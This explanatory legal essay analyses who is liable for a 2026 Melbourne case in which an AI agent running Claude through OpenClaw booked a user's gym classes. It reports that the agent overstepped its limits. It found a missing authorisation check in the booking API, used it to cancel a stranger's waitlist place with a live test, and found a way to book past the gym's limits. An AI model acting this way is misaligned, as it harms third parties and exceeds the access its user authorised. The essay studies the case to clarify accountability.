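# Who is legally responsible when an AI agent harms a third party: the 2026 gym booking case

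## What happened at the gym and who was involved

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, such as booking a class or sorting email, without its user approving each step. If the agent harms a stranger, a person or a company has to be held legally responsible, since a program cannot pay damages or serve a sentence. Security specialists used to discuss this problem through invented examples. Schneier (2026) wrote in *AI Genie in the Wild* that one such example from his talks had now happened.

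In April 2026, Andrew Bird, who works in AI, assigned an AI agent to book classes at his gym in Melbourne. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and used it to remove another member from the waitlist for a class. ABC News, part of Australia's public broadcaster, reported the incident on 10 August as the country's first known autonomous cyber attack. The only reported harm was the member's loss of a place on the waitlist.

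### The software

The "AI assistant" in the news reports was two pieces of software from different makers, a model and an agent program. The model is the trained AI system that does the reasoning, and Bird used Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. A model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it can describe how to cancel a booking but cannot cancel it. Agent software lets the model act by giving it tools, accounts and memory. Bird used OpenClaw, a free program whose code anyone may read, copy and change.

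OpenClaw and Claude work in a loop. The user types an instruction, and OpenClaw passes it to Claude with a list of the available tools. Claude outputs a command, such as a request to a booking site. OpenClaw carries it out and returns the result to Claude, which outputs the next command. The loop ends when Claude outputs a message for the user instead of another command. No human approves the steps in between unless the user has set up the agent to stop and ask.

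When a member taps "cancel" in a gym's app, the app sends a command to the booking company's computers through an API, the interface that programs use to send commands to a service. The app shows only the buttons its designers wanted members to have, but the API may accept many other commands. An agent that sends commands directly to the API is subject only to the API's own checks.

The relevant safeguard is the authorisation check, in which a system confirms that whoever sends a command is entitled to send it. A login shows that a command comes from Bird's account, but the system must also check whether that account may cancel this particular booking. Without the authorisation check, any logged-in member can cancel any other member's place without stealing a password.

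### The sequence

Popular classes at the gym filled quickly. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, a post on his employer's website, Bird described growing tired of refreshing the booking page. He gave the job to the agent, which booked him a class. Minutes later, it messaged him that it had found a way to book well past the last date the gym's rules allowed members to book.

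It is unclear how far past the limit the agent could book. The ABC's story said months in one place and several weeks in another, a mismatch that one of Schneier's readers noticed. The accounts also disagree on whether the agent used this first flaw or only found it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent booked Bird into classes months ahead, while Bird's own post says only that it could. A lawyer would want to know which, because finding a flaw and using it are different acts.

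Bird was also fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that the API didn't check authorisation before cancelling other people's reservations. It had tested this on the person in first place, and the cancellation had gone through. "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already," it wrote.

Removing the first person in the queue moved everyone else up one place, so the members in second and third place gained as much as Bird did. Bird was still two places short of the position he had asked about and did not have a spot in the class.

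Bird told the agent to undo the change, but it could not. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the booking system checked entitlement when someone made a booking or joined a waitlist, but not when someone cancelled. The agent could therefore remove a stranger from the queue but could not put them back. Bird received this news over WhatsApp at 8.48 pm, in a message that added that the member would have to rejoin, which would mean going to the back of the queue.

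Bird then had the agent draft an email to the booking company. The draft explained the flaw, suggested fixes and compared the faulty command with those that made the proper check. The agent sent it to Bird for approval, and he replied, "Yeah, send it." The idea was Bird's, and he stresses in his post that he had to tell the agent to write the email. The Next Web's heading about the agent writing the disclosure "itself" is fair only as a description of the drafting.

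Nobody has established the exact date. Bird wrote his post in April 2026, in the week Anthropic announced Mythos, a more powerful model that it held back from general release. *Incident 1642* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, gives 30 April, perhaps as a month-end placeholder. PBS put the event in August, when the ABC broke the story.

### The parties

The user is Bird. The ABC called him only "Andrew" and described his employer as a company that sells AI products to businesses. Fox News identified him as head of AI at Affinda, an Australian software company. He chose the agent software and the model, let the agent act for him inside the gym's system, and gave it the task. His job may count against him, since courts often ask what a person in the defendant's position ought to have foreseen, and a head of AI ought to foresee more about agents than most gym members.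 In his post after the event, he accepted that agents need generous permissions to be useful and called this a trade-off worth making.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, created OpenClaw. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the program was released in November 2025, runs on the user's own computer, acts without waiting for a prompt, and is most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, writes that it was first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, then OpenClaw, all within a week. By March 2026, more than 260,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had marked it as a favourite.

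Steinberger told the Australian Computer Society's news site that the gym case was "pretty fun" and that any agent software could have done the same. He also said that the newest models from the leading laboratories would usually refuse. Both remarks shift attention from OpenClaw to the model, as one would expect from OpenClaw's creator. In the same article, Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, said that OpenClaw gives a model tools and planning "without strong guardrails".

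Anthropic made the model but was not involved in OpenClaw, which works with whichever model its user connects to it. According to Bird's post, the model was Claude Opus 4.6, though Steinberger pointed out that the news story did not specify the version of Claude. In April, Anthropic cut off Claude subscribers from OpenClaw because of the cost of the traffic. It did not respond to requests for comment from the ABC or, later, Fox News.

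The case also involves two businesses, the gym and the booking service that supplies its software. No published account names either. The booking service wrote the API that lacked the check. The gym dealt with the members and presumably had no part in writing the code. Bird called the booking service a major provider, so other gyms probably relied on the same commands. The Next Web reported that the company told the ABC it does not discuss specific security matters, whereas Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reported that it did not respond. In either case, the company has not publicly confirmed the flaw.

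The public record contains almost nothing about the removed member. The agent gave Bird an account identifier, a long string of letters and digits, but the member's name has not become public. Nobody appears to have contacted this person. Unless the gym or the booking service traced the identifier, the member may have blamed the lost place on a glitch and would then have no reason to sue.

### What is uncertain

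The most legally important dispute is about the order of events. In the more common version, reported by Fox News, Axios, ACS and Gupta (2026) in *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security*, Bird asked to move up, and the agent then looked for a way to do it and cancelled the first person's place. The Next Web reports that the agent had already cancelled the place before Bird asked, unprompted, while testing what it could do.

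The ABC's wording probably explains the split. In the passage that Schneier reproduces, Bird asks whether he can move to the top, and the agent tells him it "had kicked another gym-goer off the list" while testing its capabilities. That "had" could place the cancellation before Bird's question or only before the agent's answer. An agent asked what is possible may find out by trying before it replies, which would explain both the "had" and the "already" in its message without any earlier cancellation. However, The Next Web explicitly reports that the ABC put the cancellation before the request. Nearly all the outlets supporting the more common version were retelling one report, so their number proves little. The times on the WhatsApp messages would show which came first.

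If the cancellation came before Bird asked about the waitlist, his only instruction at that point was to book classes, and his question didn't cause the cancellation. If it came after, the agent was pursuing an aim that Bird had just given it. Florian Roth, a security researcher, criticized Bird on the social network X for asking to be moved to first place when no legitimate feature existed for doing that. Roth has a point, although asking whether something can be done is not the same as ordering it done by any means. In either case, Bird did not ask the agent to remove anyone.

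The other member lost the first spot on a class waitlist. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, calls this a reservation in its title, as did several newspaper headlines. The agent's message also used that word, because the API's command for cancelling reservations covered waitlist entries too. The loss has to be valued differently from the loss of a reservation, because the member did not yet have a place in the class, only a chance of one, perhaps a very good one, that depended on somebody else dropping out.

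Some readers doubt that any of this took place. Bird sells AI for a living, and a story about an alarmingly capable agent could help his business. The most popular comment in a Reddit discussion, quoted by ACS, made this complaint. Bird has since deleted his post without explaining why, and he declined an interview with the BBC. The post described cancelling other members' places only as something the agent could do, and mentioned neither the move from fourth to third nor the failed attempt to undo it. The claim that a real person lost a place comes from what Bird later told and showed the ABC. The incident database relies on the post and the ABC's story, so all of the evidence comes from Bird.

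Other doubts are weaker. If the gym's system did not check authorisation for cancellations, the agent could have removed the other member using Bird's own account. This answers the objection from one of Schneier's readers that the gym must have let the agent pose as anyone it wished. The agent's explanation of why it could remove the member but not restore them is also coherent and technically ordinary. A copy of the post dates from May, well before the press took an interest. A test by the security firm Aikido supports the account's plausibility. In August, Aikido recreated the set-up with a mock booking system and saw Claude Opus 4.6 cancel other members' places, as ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026) summarised. The deletion has an innocent explanation too, since newspapers around the world describe Bird as the owner of a hacking program, which gives him good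 reason to stop publishing his recollections.

The story is probably true in outline, but its details are unproven. To establish them, a court would need the WhatsApp thread, OpenClaw's activity log and the booking service's records.

### How the press put the question

The ABC's headline called the event a hack and a cyber attack, and many outlets followed. These words suggest a crime, but the stories mostly described an accident. *He Just Wanted a Gym Reservation* (Tiarsmith, 2026), a piece for an investors' website, says in its headline that the assistant committed a cyberattack, then states that there was no criminal intent and no breach of Bird's authorisation. Whether Bird's authorisation was breached is an open legal question. His membership clearly let him cancel his own place, but it is much less clear that it let him, or anything acting for him, cancel someone else's.

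IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System* (2026), published the day after the ABC's story, said the case raised two questions, who is legally accountable and what the incident implies for small businesses. Gupta, writing for an Australian small-business magazine, took up the second. Small firms tend to buy their booking systems, and Gupta suggested that they ask the supplier what checks separate one customer's account from another's. On the first question, Gupta wrote that none of Bird, OpenClaw and the AI provider is clearly liable under current Australian law, which leaves open the possibility that a court would hold at least one of them liable.

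Most reporters drew on the list of parties that the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney gave the ABC: the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and the operator of the vulnerable system. Commentators disagreed about who was to blame. Roth pointed to the user, while Graham Barlow of TechRadar thought that the gym's system should never have been so easy to break. Engadget's Lawrence Bonk defended Bird, asking whether he was supposed to request a gym class "without any hacking". Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told ACS that the user's goal was the trigger, the AI's autonomy the accelerant and the broken authorisation the vulnerability. One of Schneier's readers predicted that the user would end up responsible because the big companies would write that into their terms of service.

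The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, discussed the case in a notice that relied on the ABC's report. ASD (2026) described the removal as achieving the user's task in an unintended way that he "didn't explicitly approve". It warned users to keep agents to low-risk tasks and told software developers to scan their products for flaws, but did not accuse anyone of an offence.

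### Four kinds of legal answer

"Who is responsible?" is several questions in law, and a single event can raise all of them. The answers can differ, so a person whom no jury would convict may still have to pay compensation.

In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. For most serious offences, it must also prove a state of mind, such as intention or recklessness (unjustifiably taking a risk one knows to be substantial). The natural charge in the gym case would be some form of unauthorised access to a computer system or unauthorised change to its data. Bird's natural defence is that, by his own account, he learned of the cancellation only after it had gone through.

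The removed member would be more interested in tort. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. The claimant has to show only that the case is more likely true than not, and needs no earlier dealings with the defendant, so the removed member could in principle sue Bird, Anthropic or the makers of OpenClaw. The most common tort claim is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care where the law required it. Negligence may not cover the loss of a place on a waitlist.

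As a rule, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The removed member presumably had a membership agreement with the gym, which presumably had a supply agreement with the booking service. Bird also had a gym membership, and the gym could check its terms for a rule against what his agent did. One of Schneier's readers thought the gym should expel him, which would be a contractual remedy of a sort. But Bird had no such agreement with the member his agent removed.

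A regulator can also act without waiting for a victim to sue. In Australia, the Competition and Consumer Commission enforces consumer law and the Information Commissioner enforces privacy law. Both can investigate a business and take it to court for penalties. They would be more likely to pursue the companies than a man booking a fitness class.

Gupta wrote on 12 August 2026 that no formal complaint had been reported. The Fox News account from later that month mentions no charge, lawsuit or investigation.

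## Whose act the law takes it to be

Hayden Delaney, the technology lawyer consulted by the ABC, pointed out that software is not a legal person and that "only a legal person can be liable at law". The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* quotes the remark and describes the result as "something of a legal vacuum". A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings qualify, and so do companies. Delaney's two statements are correct, but they invite a bad argument:

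1. The AI agent removed the member from the waitlist.
2. The AI agent is not a legal person.
3. Only a legal person can be liable.
4. Therefore, nobody is liable for removing the member.

The second and third premises show only that the agent is not liable. The conclusion that nobody is liable also requires the premise that only whoever performs a harmful act can be liable for it. No legal system works that way. Employers pay for collisions their drivers cause, and manufacturers pay for injuries from kettles that explode. Dogs, like Claude, are not legal persons, yet their owners regularly pay for bites.

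Delaney called the choice among the four possible defendants an "unknown area of liability in Australia", according to Security Affairs' *Gym Booking Task Turns Into Real-World AI Cyberattack*, but he did not draw the bad conclusion himself. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* says that because an AI agent cannot be liable, liability for what it does has to go "upstream" to a recognised legal person. Lawyers call this attribution. It can also undermine the first premise, since a court may treat the agent's act as Bird's.

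### The agent as the user's tool

The simplest form of attribution treats OpenClaw and Claude as Bird's instruments. If a gardener's timer turns on a sprinkler at night and the water floods a neighbour's cellar, the gardener cannot blame the timer. Likewise, the command that reached the booking service was Bird's, because a program he had set running sent it from his account.

Attributing the act to a person does not by itself make that person liable. In most of tort law, the claimant must also show that the defendant intended the harm or was careless. A sprinkler cannot be careless, so there is no carelessness to attribute to its owner. The gardener's liability would depend on what the gardener knew about the timer and the slope of the lawn. Bird's would depend on how he set up the agent and what he asked it to do, which is a question about his own duty of care.

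It is also less clear whose tool the agent was. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, but Claude runs on Anthropic's, and Anthropic's training shaped what Claude would do if it found an unprotected command. It is reasonable to call the whole arrangement Bird's tool, since he chose the parts and gave the task, but that doesn't rule out claims against the parts' makers.

The best-known decision along these lines is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, from February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and he needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto. On Air Canada's website, he read in a chatbot's answer that he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused. He claimed C$880, his estimate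 of the difference in fares, in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that handles small claims.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. Moffatt also had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another.

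Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision does little to help the removed member. A small-claims tribunal does not bind the courts of its own province, let alone those of Victoria. More importantly, negligent misrepresentation requires someone to have relied on a statement, and the removed member never saw anything that Bird's agent wrote. Rivers's quick rejection of the defence that the software was responsible for itself is still relevant, since that defence would fail for Bird as it did for Air Canada.

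The law firm Mallesons reads the case more broadly. Its *Agentic AI* advises Australian organisations that the safest approach is to assume they will be liable for what their AI agents do. That is sensible advice for a cautious client, but it is a weaker claim than saying they will be liable. Mallesons knew of no Australian case on the subject when it wrote.

### The agent as if it were human

Computer scientists and lawyers use the word "agent" differently. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai 2026) begins with a definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's well-known textbook, in which a rational agent selects the action it expects to maximise its performance measure. In the common law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control. Software cannot agree to anything, so OpenClaw is not an agent in the legal sense.

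An AI agent still closely resembles an agent in the legal sense. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* compares OpenClaw with the traditional agent, whom a principal authorises to pursue a goal by the agent's own means and judgment, within limits. A court could apply the rules of agency by analogy, and those rules depend on the agent's authority.

Actual authority is authority the principal has given, in words or by implication. Bird expressly authorised the agent to book classes. He also implicitly authorised the ordinary steps in booking a class, such as logging in or perhaps cancelling one of his own bookings to make room for another, but removing a stranger is not one of those steps.

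If Bird asked about moving to the top of the waitlist before the cancellation, the removed member's lawyer could argue that no legitimate way of doing so existed and that Bird had impliedly authorised whatever would work. That argument has no basis if the cancellation came first. The Next Web has published both versions, and its article quoting Delaney puts the request first.

Apparent authority protects people who rely on what the principal has said or done when they deal with an agent. A company that gives someone the title of purchasing manager may have to honour that person's orders even if it had secretly forbidden them. The gym could use this rule against Bird. He had connected the agent to his account, so the gym could reasonably treat a booking from that account as his and charge him a fee if he did not turn up. The removed member could not use the rule because that member had never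 dealt with the agent or known it existed.

A principal can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The act then counts as if the principal had authorised it from the start. Ratification requires that the principal know the important facts and show, by words or conduct, an intention to adopt the act. Keeping the proceeds can be enough. If a friend sells your car without permission and you keep the money after learning of the sale, you have probably ratified it.

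Bird knew the important facts once he had read the agent's message, and the cancellation moved him from fourth place to third. But he told the agent to reverse the cancellation, which is close to the opposite of adopting it. And keeping a benefit counts as ratification only if the person had a real choice about keeping it. In *The Liddesdale* (1900), the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for the Australian colonies, held that a shipowner had not ratified unauthorised repairs by taking back the repaired ship, since he could hardly have taken the ship without them.

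Bird had slightly more choice than the shipowner. He could not restore the removed member, but he could have left the waitlist or rejoined at the back. No account reports that he did either. Giving up third place would have undone his gain without helping the removed member, so a court would probably not treat keeping it as ratification. A court would be more likely to find ratification if he had thanked the agent and told it to remove the two members still ahead of him too.

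Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for torts that an employee commits in the course of employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong and did not authorise the particular act. The employer is not liable if the employee goes off "on a frolic of their own", an old phrase that Mallesons quotes, but disobeying orders is not enough to count as a frolic. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the path of a rival bus, against written orders not to obstruct other buses. The company was still liable, because the driver was competing for passengers on its behalf. A human assistant on Bird's payroll who removed a stranger to improve Bird's place in a queue would look much like that driver.

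Australian law is unlikely to extend the rule to software such as OpenClaw, since the High Court of Australia has refused to extend it even to a priest. In *Bird v DP* (2024), which is named after a Catholic bishop and not the gym member, the court limited vicarious liability to employment. The diocese was therefore not vicariously liable for abuse by a priest, however closely his position resembled an employee's.

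A deeper obstacle is that vicarious liability is liability for somebody else's tort, and software cannot commit a tort because it owes no legal duties. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges who publish opinions on how English law applies to new technology, reached this conclusion in 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce reasoned that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable.

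The removed member has to show that Bird himself did something wrong. This is odd, because if Bird had employed a person to book his classes instead of using software, he might have been liable for that person's misconduct without any fault of his own.

### Contracts made by machines

Legislatures dealt with one part of the attribution problem long ago, with online shopping in mind. Under Australia's Electronic Transactions Act 1999, a contract made by an automated system is not invalid merely because no human reviewed the system's actions. Victoria and the other Australian states have similar Acts. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knows what the agents are doing.

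Suppose Bird's agent had bought him a year's membership at a second gym. Bird could not escape the contract just by showing that no human had clicked "buy". He could still argue that he never authorised the purchase, because the Australian Act generally binds the apparent sender of a message only if that person sent or authorised it. The Act also sometimes lets a human who mistypes an order to an automated system withdraw the mistake, but it has no matching rule for mistakes by the system.

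These statutes determine whether two parties have a contract. They do not apply to the cancellation because Bird and the removed member were not making a contract.

The leading case on automated contracts that go wrong is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Mallesons alludes to it as the one decision on mistake in automated transactions. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that needed no human involvement. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine cut its platform off from outside price data, and most of the usual offers disappeared. The platform then automatically closed out some customers who had traded with borrowed money by buying ether, a cryptocurrency, for them at whatever price was on offer.

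B2C2's offers were almost the only ones left. When market data was missing, its program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made completed orders irreversible.

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because of mistake. A contract can fail if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked to the programmer who wrote B2C2's software and asked whether, at any time up to the trades, the programmer had known that only a mistaken buyer would accept the price and had meant to profit from that. The programmer had not, and B2C2 won its contract claim.

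One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought any reasonable trader who saw such prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, so a court could set the trades aside. Under the majority's approach, a court looks for a guilty mind in the past. Mance's test, which is what an honest person would have thought on learning of the result, is easier to apply to an AI agent, because the agent may do things no human had considered beforehand.

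The majority relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. It therefore made sense to examine the state of mind of the person who had written the rules. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, had compared such programs to a kitchen blender and left open how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own.

The blender comparison fits Claude poorly, because Claude can respond differently to the same input and nobody wrote a rule telling it to cancel strangers' places. It is also not obvious who the programmer would be. Anthropic trained the model, Steinberger created the agent software and Bird typed the instructions, but none of them appears to have had this cancellation in mind.

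*Quoine* also concerned parties to a contract, and the removed member had no contract with Bird. The case could still matter to a stranger's claim or a prosecution that depends on someone's knowledge or recklessness. A court that followed the Singapore judges would look for that state of mind in a human, not in Claude's output.

### California's ban on one defence

California bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm "autonomously". The rule, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, was introduced as Assembly Bill 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, so it would cover both Claude and OpenClaw.

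Assemblywoman Maggy Krell called the law "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts more accurately calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", since the section removes a defence without creating a claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee discussed the bill alongside the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A plaintiff suing in negligence must still prove that lack of care.

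The section also expressly preserves other defences. A defendant may still present evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the comparative fault of others, meaning their share of the blame. Amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified this part of the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

If the gym had been in San Diego, Bird could have argued that nobody in his position would have foreseen what the agent would do, but not that the agent acted by itself. The two defences are similar enough that a good lawyer will try to present the barred one as the permitted one. But the permitted defence raises questions about what Bird knew of AI agents, which would be awkward for him because he is a head of AI.

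California's ban would apply equally to Anthropic and OpenClaw's developers. They could still point to the booking service's missing authorisation check, because the ban does not cover arguments about another party's fault. Australia has no equivalent statute and may not need one, as no Australian court has accepted the defence that California abolished.

### The English legal statement

The most detailed official-looking answer for a common-law country is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which covers only non-deliberate harm. The taskforce published the final statement on 7 July 2026, a month before the gym story broke (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind any court, though Mishcon de Reya expects English judges to find it persuasive. Because Australian tort law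 grew out of English law, the statement is also a useful guide in Melbourne, except where Australia's High Court has departed from English law.

The taskforce took autonomy as the defining feature of AI and concluded that ordinary contract and negligence law can deal with it. Many scholars disagree. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch 2025) describes a widespread "technological exceptionalism", the view that the opacity and unpredictability of AI defeat the usual ideas of causation and leave existing liability rules inadequate. The taskforce's answer was that courts already handle opaque causes, for instance in cases of industrial disease and medical negligence.

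*Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026) summarises the taskforce's conclusions about each party. Whittaker belonged to the expert group that supported the drafting, so the summary is well informed but not detached. A careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, as is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of it.

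Nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI itself, but an employer can be for an employee who misuses it. If an office manager had carelessly used an agent to book fitness classes for the staff, the employer could have had to pay for the manager's negligence. Bird was booking his own class, so Affinda is not liable on this basis.

The final version added a discussion of non-delegable duties. These are duties to protect particular people that cannot be discharged by handing the work to somebody else, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. Whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable if an AI causes the harm, even if using the AI was not careless. This partly fills the gap left by rejecting vicarious liability, but only for claimants already in a protected relationship. Bird owed no such duty to the other people on a waitlist.

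The taskforce concluded that developers and deployers are likely to be liable for harm that an AI causes autonomously unless the harm was unforeseeable, which is nearly the opposite of the bad argument's conclusion. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does when acting that way. For Anthropic, this counts against the lenient treatment of general-purpose models, because Claude is both general-purpose and, inside OpenClaw, highly autonomous.

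The taskforce's chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is the head of civil justice in England and Wales and lectured in Sydney on 18 August. In Vos (2026), *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, he described the agent as "improperly bumping its principal, Andrew, up the queue". "Principal" is a term from agency law, though Vos used it in passing. He would not presume to tell an Australian audience what Australian law was.

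### Agents without intentions

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), an influential paper by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School, proposes a way to resolve the oddity that an employer can face more liability for using a human assistant than for using software. Ayres and Balkin observe that many legal rules depend on what somebody intended, so if AI programs have no intentions, replacing a human with a program could eliminate liability. They regard the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI as the real parties. Li summarises their position as assigning responsibility to whoever is in the position of principal.

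One proposal is to judge the program's behaviour by objective standards, which do not depend on anyone's actual state of mind. The law can presume that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of an act, require reasonable care, or impose liability without fault. Under this proposal, the humans and companies behind the program must meet whichever standard applies, and they should not get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

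In the gym case, this means nobody needs to settle whether Claude "meant" to remove the member. In its message to Bird, the agent apologised and admitted that it should have used a dry run, a test that changes nothing, instead of a live command. From a human assistant, this would be good evidence of carelessness. On Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court can ask directly whether a reasonable assistant would have tested a cancellation on a real person, and it plainly would not have. Choosing a defendant is harder, because Bird, Anthropic and OpenClaw's developers could all arguably be counted among the people behind the program. The approach is a proposal for how the law should develop, and no Australian court has adopted it.

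Li cites a US lawsuit against Workday, a maker of hiring software, as an example of courts applying the same logic. In July 2024, a federal court in California let a discrimination claim proceed against Workday as the alleged agent of employers that had delegated part of their hiring to it. Li describes this as treating the AI system as the employer's agent, but the alleged agent was the company, which is a legal person and can be an agent in the ordinary sense. The case therefore supports suing the supplier of an AI system, but not treating the system itself as an agent.

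### Making the agent a legal person

A legislature could also remove the second premise of the bad argument by making AI agents legal persons. Companies are already legal persons, and they have no minds either. The legislature could require each registered AI agent to carry insurance or hold a fund, so that victims could claim against the agent without having to work out which of several humans was at fault. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might one day have the status of "electronic persons", but the EU has not enacted the idea. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* notes that the Law Commission of England and Wales has more recently raised legal personality for some AI systems in a discussion paper.

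The main objection to making an AI agent a legal person is that the people behind it would use it to avoid liability. If Bird's OpenClaw installation had been a legal person, the removed member could have won a judgment against an agent with no bank account, while Bird and the companies argued that the agent was the proper defendant.

Waltermann, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, lists this objection among three misconceptions about the legal responsibility of AI. The other two are that AI cannot be responsible because it is not a "real agent", and that it should not be responsible for the same reason. Waltermann has a point, because the law defines legal personality. A statute could make the agent liable alongside its user and developers, much as a company director who personally commits a tort can be liable together with the company.

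That reply shows that a careful statute could prevent the hiding, but not what the removed member would gain. The money would have to come from the user, the developers or their insurers, and a legislature could require them to insure or pay without making the software a person. If it did make the software a person, it would have to decide whether that person was the Claude model, which serves a vast number of users at once, or the copy of OpenClaw on Bird's computer, which he could delete. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to artificial intelligence.

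## Whether the cancellation was unlawful computer access

The ABC called the removal a hack, but that word does not appear in Australia's computer offences. To convict someone, a prosecutor would have to prove that the person caused data to be accessed or modified, was not entitled to do so, and had a guilty state of mind at the time. The agent modified data when it deleted a waitlist entry, and Bird almost certainly had no right to delete it. It is much more doubtful that he or any other person had a guilty state of mind.

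### The Australian offences

The Australian Government's *Cybercrime Act 2001* put the national computer offences into Part 10.7 of the Criminal Code. The most serious one that fits the gym case is section 477.2, which carries up to ten years in prison. According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 308D Crimes Act 1900*, the defendant must have caused an unauthorised modification of data held in a computer, known that it was unauthorised, and been reckless as to whether it would impair access to data, or the data's reliability, security or operation.

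Doogue + George's *Unauthorised Modification of Data to Cause Impairment (Commonwealth)* describes deleting or removing data as the typical conduct for this offence. The cancellation would probably count, because removing the first person from the waitlist made it an unreliable record of who was waiting. The offence now extends to a private company's booking system because Parliament removed the requirement for a Commonwealth connection in 2012, although the law firm's description includes that requirement.

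Section 478.1 is a lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of two years. It covers unauthorised access to or modification of "restricted data" and does not require impairment, but the defendant must have intended the access or modification and known it was unauthorised. Victoria's Crimes Act 1958 has close equivalents of both offences in sections 247C and 247G. The elements of section 247G, as listed in Criminal Solicitors Melbourne's *Unauthorised Access to or Modification of Restricted Data*, match those of section 478.1, so a Melbourne prosecutor would gain little by choosing one statute over the other.

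Under section 476.2 of the Code, a person causes a modification if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, so it matters less whose act the cancellation was. Bird probably caused the deletion in this sense, because he set the agent running and connected it to his account. Anthropic and Steinberger may have contributed substantially too. Causation would therefore rule out few of the possible defendants, and the case would depend on what each of them knew.

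### When the system allows it

One reply is that nothing was hacked. The agent used Bird's own login, and there was no check to get past.

This reply is mistaken because a computer may do things its owner does not allow. Under section 476.2, a modification is unauthorised if the person is "not entitled" to cause it. The High Court of Australia rejected a similar argument about a much simpler machine in *Kennison v Daire* (1986). Kennison had closed his bank account but used his old card to withdraw $200 from the bank's cash machine while it was offline. The bank had programmed the machine, when offline, to pay up to $200 to anyone with a card and the right code, without checking that the account still existed. The court upheld his conviction for larceny because programming the machine to allow the withdrawal did not mean the bank had consented to it.

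Access can be unauthorised even with a valid login. In a 1999 extradition case involving American Express, an employee was able to open any customer's account but had authority to open only those assigned to her. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that opening the others was unauthorised, even though they contained the same kind of data. In *DPP v Murdoch* (1993), a judge in Victoria took a similar approach to a bank employee who had permission to use the bank's computer, asking whether that permission had an express or implied limit that excluded what he did. Bird's permission to cancel his own bookings surely had an implied limit that excluded other people's.

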